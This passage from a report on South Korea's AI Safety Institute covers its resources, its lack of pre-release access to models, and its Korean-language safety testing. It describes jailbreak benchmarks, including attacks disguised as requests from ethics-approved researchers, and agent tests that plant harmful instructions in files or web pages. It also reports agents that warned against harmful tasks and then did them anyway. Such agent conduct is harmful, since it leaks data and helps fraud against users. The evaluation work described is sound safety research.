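None of the reported terms gives the institute access to unreleased models. The ministry confirmed in August that no developer had ever given the institute an unreleased model to test for hacking abilities. South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for such tests, and the ministry didn't say whether it would create one.

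The director told Kim Dong-won that the institute had taken part in evaluations before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed AI. This may be consistent with the ministry's account, because evaluators can check a new service even when the model behind it is already public.

Late access limits what an evaluation can achieve, because people may already be using a dangerous ability if the institute finds it after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. The United States and Britain are in a stronger position. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI take part in the US centre's tests before launch. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials and companies discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with closed models that pose serious national security risks.

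The director sees another possible route to influence. The United States and China may be unwilling to let each other inspect their most important models, and he told Kim Dong-won that South Korea would be ready to act as a third-country evaluator. This is only an idea for now, and it would require technical skill, the trust of two rival governments, and access to the models.

### Six evaluators and five servers

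In September 2026, Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly, released figures from the ministry and the institute showing that the evaluation office had seven staff. One worked on law and norms, leaving six to test models.

| Country | Staff | Planned staff | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | Not given | 8.9 billion won |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23.2 billion won |
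| Japan | 31 | 60 this year, 200 in the long term | over 80 billion won |
| Britain | about 200, over 100 of them technical | Not given | about 121.6 billion won |

The staff numbers may exaggerate the gap, because South Korea's figure covers only technical evaluators, while Britain's covers the whole institute and the American and Japanese figures may be broader too. Korea AISI reported that about 30 of its researchers attended the January exchange with American weapons specialists, so its total research staff may be close to Japan's current 31.

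The budget gap is harder to dismiss. Britain spends almost 14 times as much as South Korea, and the director told Yoo in October 2025 that he expected a sharp increase in the year the Korean figure covers.

The institute has five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run large AI models, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office said this was not enough to properly test models with trillions of parameters or models without safeguards. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs a terabyte of memory just to load. Britain's institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

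Testing would still require people even if the institute had more servers. In the joint test with Singapore, researchers accessed the models through online services, so the institute didn't need to run them on its own machines. But researchers still had to build the tasks, write the criteria and check runs by hand. Four of the report's eight authors work at the Korean institute. If all four belong to the evaluation office, this project occupied two-thirds of the office's technical staff for at least part of the year.

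### Independence and outside help

Lee Jeong-heon blames part of the problem on the institute's place inside ETRI, which he says makes it harder to hire specialists and evaluate models independently. He wants the National Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence and control over its budget and staff.

The hiring argument is plausible, since an institute competing with AI companies for a few specialists would benefit from setting its own terms. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because the science ministry oversees ETRI and runs the sovereign model project, which develops Korean foundation models that the institute evaluates. Leaving ETRI wouldn't remove this conflict if the ministry still controlled the institute's funding.

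Independence wouldn't guarantee access either. Britain's institute is part of the government, yet developers give it models before release. Its money, expertise and close relationship with the United States seem more likely reasons for that access. South Korea's institute has such a small team that developers have little reason to share unreleased models with it, and without access the team can't gain much experience of testing them.

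The director wants specialist companies to take on evaluations in their own fields, because testing whether a model helps make dangerous chemicals requires different knowledge from testing whether a chatbot is addictive for teenagers. The institute would help these companies reach an international standard. Relying on them could expand testing faster than government hiring would, but evaluators who depend on developers for business would need protection from pressure to give favorable results.

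The institute would give Korean companies shared computing equipment and evaluation tools in the isolated test facility he has requested. The joint test with Singapore shows why isolation is useful. The Korean system used a real Slack workspace because a realistic local copy was hard to build, so an agent's mistaken post could reach actual users. The damage there would have been small, but an agent looking for ways to break into computers could do far more harm.

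## Korean-language testing and technical standards

A model that behaves safely in English may not do so in Korean. The institute's director gave this as a reason for South Korea to run its own tests when speaking to Kim Dong-won in November 2026. The same model can score differently in the two languages, so a good result from abroad doesn't show how safe it is for Korean users.

Models learn from much more English than Korean, and a safeguard that works in English may not work in Korean. Some harms are also specific to Korea. An English test translated into Korean won't cover fraud involving *jeonse*, a rental system in which tenants hand over a large lump-sum deposit, or questions about Dokdo, islands that South Korea controls and Japan claims. Other local mistakes do no real harm. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that suggests red ink for name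 tags in South Korea, where writing a person's name in red is taboo.

### Tests written for local conditions

XL-SafetyBench covers ten countries, with one language for each. KT, a Korean telecoms company, announced it in June 2026. The institute also took part, and two of the 17 authors work there. According to *KT Releases XL-SafetyBench* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026), the institute helped make the tests reflect each country's laws, institutions and culture.

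The benchmark has 450 attacks and 100 everyday scenarios per country. Each attack disguises a harmful request, for example as a message from a researcher with ethics approval. Each scenario hides a cultural mistake in a longer, ordinary request, and the model passes if it points out the mistake. AI models drafted the items, and two native speakers from each country chose the final ones.

Across ten leading models, the attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time for South Korea and 34.5% for the United States. Only the United Arab Emirates had a higher rate, at 57.0%. Against Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 74% of the Korean attacks succeeded, compared with 29% of the American ones. However, the attacks differ from country to country, so the Korean ones may have been harder to defend against.

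The models detected 60% of the mistakes in the Korean scenarios, more than for any other country except the United States, so a lack of information about Korea is not a good explanation for the gap. Having information about a custom isn't always enough, however. Across all ten countries, models detected 83% of the cultural problems when a short question raised them directly, but only 50% when they were hidden in a longer task.

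KT's other benchmark, KSAFE-MM, tests models that take images as well as text. Its topics include jeonse fraud and Dokdo, according to Seo Young-wook's *KT Releases Korean AI Safety Criteria* (2026). The institute seems to have had no part in the benchmark, since Kim, An and colleagues' *KSAFE-MM* (2026) lists only authors from KT and Korea University.

Kim and colleagues also checked how much a plain translation misses by testing one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, on two Korean versions of an existing English benchmark. One was a direct translation, and the other added Korean places and references. The share of harmful answers rose from 37.4% on the translation to 40.1% on the adapted version. The rise is small, probably because only 8% to 10% of the English questions had any cultural content to adapt. The limited effect of adapting a test like this is a good argument for writing new questions.

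### Safeguards in ten languages

The institute's best-documented work on Korean-language safety comes from the international network's joint exercises. The first, in November 2024, tested Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. In its slides on the exercise, Korea AISI concluded that countries needed to align their methods.

The second exercise tested safeguards in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) names the two open-weight models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, but reports their results under the labels A and B. About 700 English prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). The institutes translated the prompts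 and Singapore ran the tests. Both a third AI model and human reviewers then judged whether each answer was acceptable.

Results in most languages were fairly close to those in English. On average, 85% of Model A's answers and 74% of Model B's were acceptable. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Korean, Japanese and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them.

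Korea AISI wrote the analysis of the Korean results. Its reviewers found 127 jailbreaking cases in which a model's answers really differed between Korean and English. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in the other 29. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the results come from a single run.

The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 6.7% of the Korean answers, compared with 18.9% of the Japanese ones. Across languages, the judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The marking could also be too literal, in one case failing to treat "4ever" as equivalent to "F0r3v3r".

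Some of the disagreement may be due to human error. The four Korean reviewers sometimes differed sharply with one another, and some changed their minds on a second look. The Korean team therefore proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with several grades of acceptability.

### Agents in Korean

The third exercise moved on to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the part on fraud and data leaks tested two agents, Model A, a large closed model, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new to the list, which no longer included Cantonese or Malay.

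Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were innocent, but the agent would come across a harmful instruction planted in a file or web page, or the request was vague enough that the agent might leak something by mistake. An agent passed if it refused the malicious tasks and handled the innocent ones safely.

Both agents did worse in Korean than in English:

| Agent | English, overall | Korean, overall | Korean, fraud | Korean, leaks |
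|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 59.5% | 39.5% | 34.3% | 44.8% |
| Model B | 24.0% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 18.4% |

When the Korean team compared results for the same tasks, 50 passed in English and failed in Korean, while only 9 did the reverse. The agents were more likely to ask for clarification in English and to proceed without it in Korean, which may explain part of the gap. They sometimes warned against a harmful task and then did it anyway.

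The team concluded that models need more safety training in Korean. That is reasonable, but the pass rates don't measure only safety. An agent could fail an innocent task just because it couldn't get a tool to work. The team recommended calculating refusals separately.

Two AI judges also graded the agents. In Korean, they disagreed with the human reviewers on 9% and 16% of the fraud tasks, but on 25% and 28% of the leak tasks. Leaks are probably harder to judge because the same information may be fine to send to one person but not another.

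Korea AISI also varied Model A's temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It then tested six open-weight models and found that larger ones generally passed more often. The one exception was a large model that did worse on fraud than its smaller version, and the team couldn't explain why.

### AssurAI and Kanana

Other Korean organisations have built test data that anyone can use. The best documented example is AssurAI, which the university KAIST built with TTA, the University of Seoul, Keimyung University, Kakao and the data company Selectstar. The institute isn't among the builders.

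*AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapted 35 risk factors from two international lists. The risks range from weapons, child abuse and fraud to overreliance on AI and the loss of human autonomy. A group of experts chose risks that were relevant both internationally and in South Korea, and that they could easily build data for. The last condition is practical, but it favours risks that are easy to turn into test questions.

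About 83% of the 11,480 items test text, and the rest test images, video or audio. Experts wrote the first tenth to guide the crowdworkers who produced the others. Three people labelled each item independently, a separate panel looked for errors and bias, and Kakao tried the data on commercial models. In a trial with four open-weight text models, LG's EXAONE 3.5 had the highest average safety score, 3.90 out of 5, and Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest, 3.30.

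TTA also worked with the institute to evaluate Kakao's Kanana, in what the two announced as South Korea's first AI safety evaluation. Lee Na-yeon mentioned the evaluation in June 2026 but gave no date, datasets, comparison models or scores. If the evaluators used AssurAI, they tested Kakao's model on data that Kakao had helped to build.

In August 2026 Kakao announced that two small Kanana 2 models were safer than Google and Alibaba models of similar size, but it had tested them on its own platform, as Byun Sang-geun (2026) reported in *Kakao's Kanana 2 Beats Google and Alibaba AI on Safety*. The following month Kakao and the institute agreed to build a safety evaluation system together, according to Ko Jae-woo (2026) in *Kakao and AI Safety Institute Sign Agreement*. The agreement could lead to a more independent check of Kakao's safety claims.

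### Sovereign models and the institute's own data

The institute has also evaluated models in the sovereign model project. Its director told Kim Dong-won about this work when describing the institute's achievements in its first two years, but the institute hasn't released the results.

For XL-SafetyBench, Choi and colleagues tested 27 models from particular countries, including the large Korean models A.X-K1, EXAONE and SOLAR. Most detected fewer than 15% of the cultural mistakes in scenarios from their own countries. Several seemed to resist attacks well only because they gave irrelevant or incoherent answers. A useful report on the sovereign models would need to count these answers separately from proper refusals.

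The institute has built Korean benchmark data, which it plans to use in its tests with OpenAI. Lee Na-yeon reported that the two also intend to cooperate on international standards. She did not give the dataset's size or a date for the tests.

If the institute shared the questions that OpenAI's models had failed, OpenAI could fix the problems more easily. But it could also train later models on those questions, which would make a good score less meaningful.

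### A specification for AI testing

Testers also need an agreed procedure so that others can trust their results. South Korea led the work on one such procedure, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which two international standards bodies issued on 3 November 2025. ETRI calls it an international standard, but it is formally a technical specification, which is used for subjects that are still developing.

The specification adapts existing rules for software testing to AI. It adds one level of testing for the data that developers use to train a model and another for the trained model. Testers identify the main risks first and use them to decide where to put their effort. The specification also covers:

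- **Bias testing**, which looks for unfair results for particular groups.
- **Adversarial testing**, which uses inputs designed to make a model malfunction.
- **Drift testing**, which checks whether a model's performance gets worse after people start using it.

ETRI's Intelligence & Information Standards Research Section led the work. Jeon Jong-hong, a principal researcher there, proposed the specification and edited it with Stuart Reid of STA Testing Consulting. ETRI's account doesn't mention the safety institute. The institute probably didn't play a large role, because it was less than a year old when the five-year project ended.

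The institute could contribute more to later parts of the series. Jeon is editing one on red teaming, with a target date of December 2027, and ETRI plans another on AI benchmarks. The AI Basic Act lists standardisation among the institute's tasks, but ETRI hasn't announced a role for the institute in either part.

### Getting other countries to accept Korean results

The director wants other countries to accept safety results from South Korea. The institute plans to align its criteria and methods with those of major countries so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each one. He told Kim Dong-won that Korean testing shouldn't become an extra burden on companies.

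This aim is in tension with his case for testing in Korean. If a score in one language can't show how a model behaves in another, other governments would have less reason to accept Korean-language scores than results that depend less on language, such as whether a model can break into a computer network.

Even then, the institutes would need test systems that give similar results, unlike those in the joint test with Singapore. Governments would also have to agree on whose results to accept, and for which purposes.

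So far the institute's partners have agreed to work on methods, and none of the reported terms commits another government to accept a Korean result. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *South Korea Aims to Become a "Third-Party Evaluator"* that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that the network's members share results and develop common criteria. Jeon told Kim that a company can't create a standard just by calling something one, because international standards need a public process and consensus.

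### An evaluator between the United States and China

The director's idea of South Korea as a third-country evaluator would need much more than common methods. The idea came up as the United States and China were starting to discuss AI safety. The United States had proposed that each country notify the other of serious AI accidents, but China had not given a clear answer. A notification system would not settle who checks the danger. The director thinks AI could eventually come under an international control regime like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

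He says South Korea would first need both frontier AI technology and the skill to test it, and he considers Britain the leader in such testing. Park Ji-hwan, head of the Korean company ThinkforBL, puts more weight on practical experience and wants South Korea to try out international criteria in its own industries and public services, then report what works. He compares this to blood pressure, where doctors needed extensive clinical experience to decide when to start treatment.

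China's trust may be harder to win. China was not one of the ten founding members of the international network, and the institute has been building ties with American agencies and developers. Chinese officials might reasonably worry that anything the institute learned about a Chinese model would reach the US government.

Kim Dong-won reports no agreement with either country. But in August 2026 the director told the British side, which coordinates the international evaluation network, that South Korea would take an active part in any joint evaluations by the institutes. That is a much smaller commitment, and it wouldn't require China's consent.
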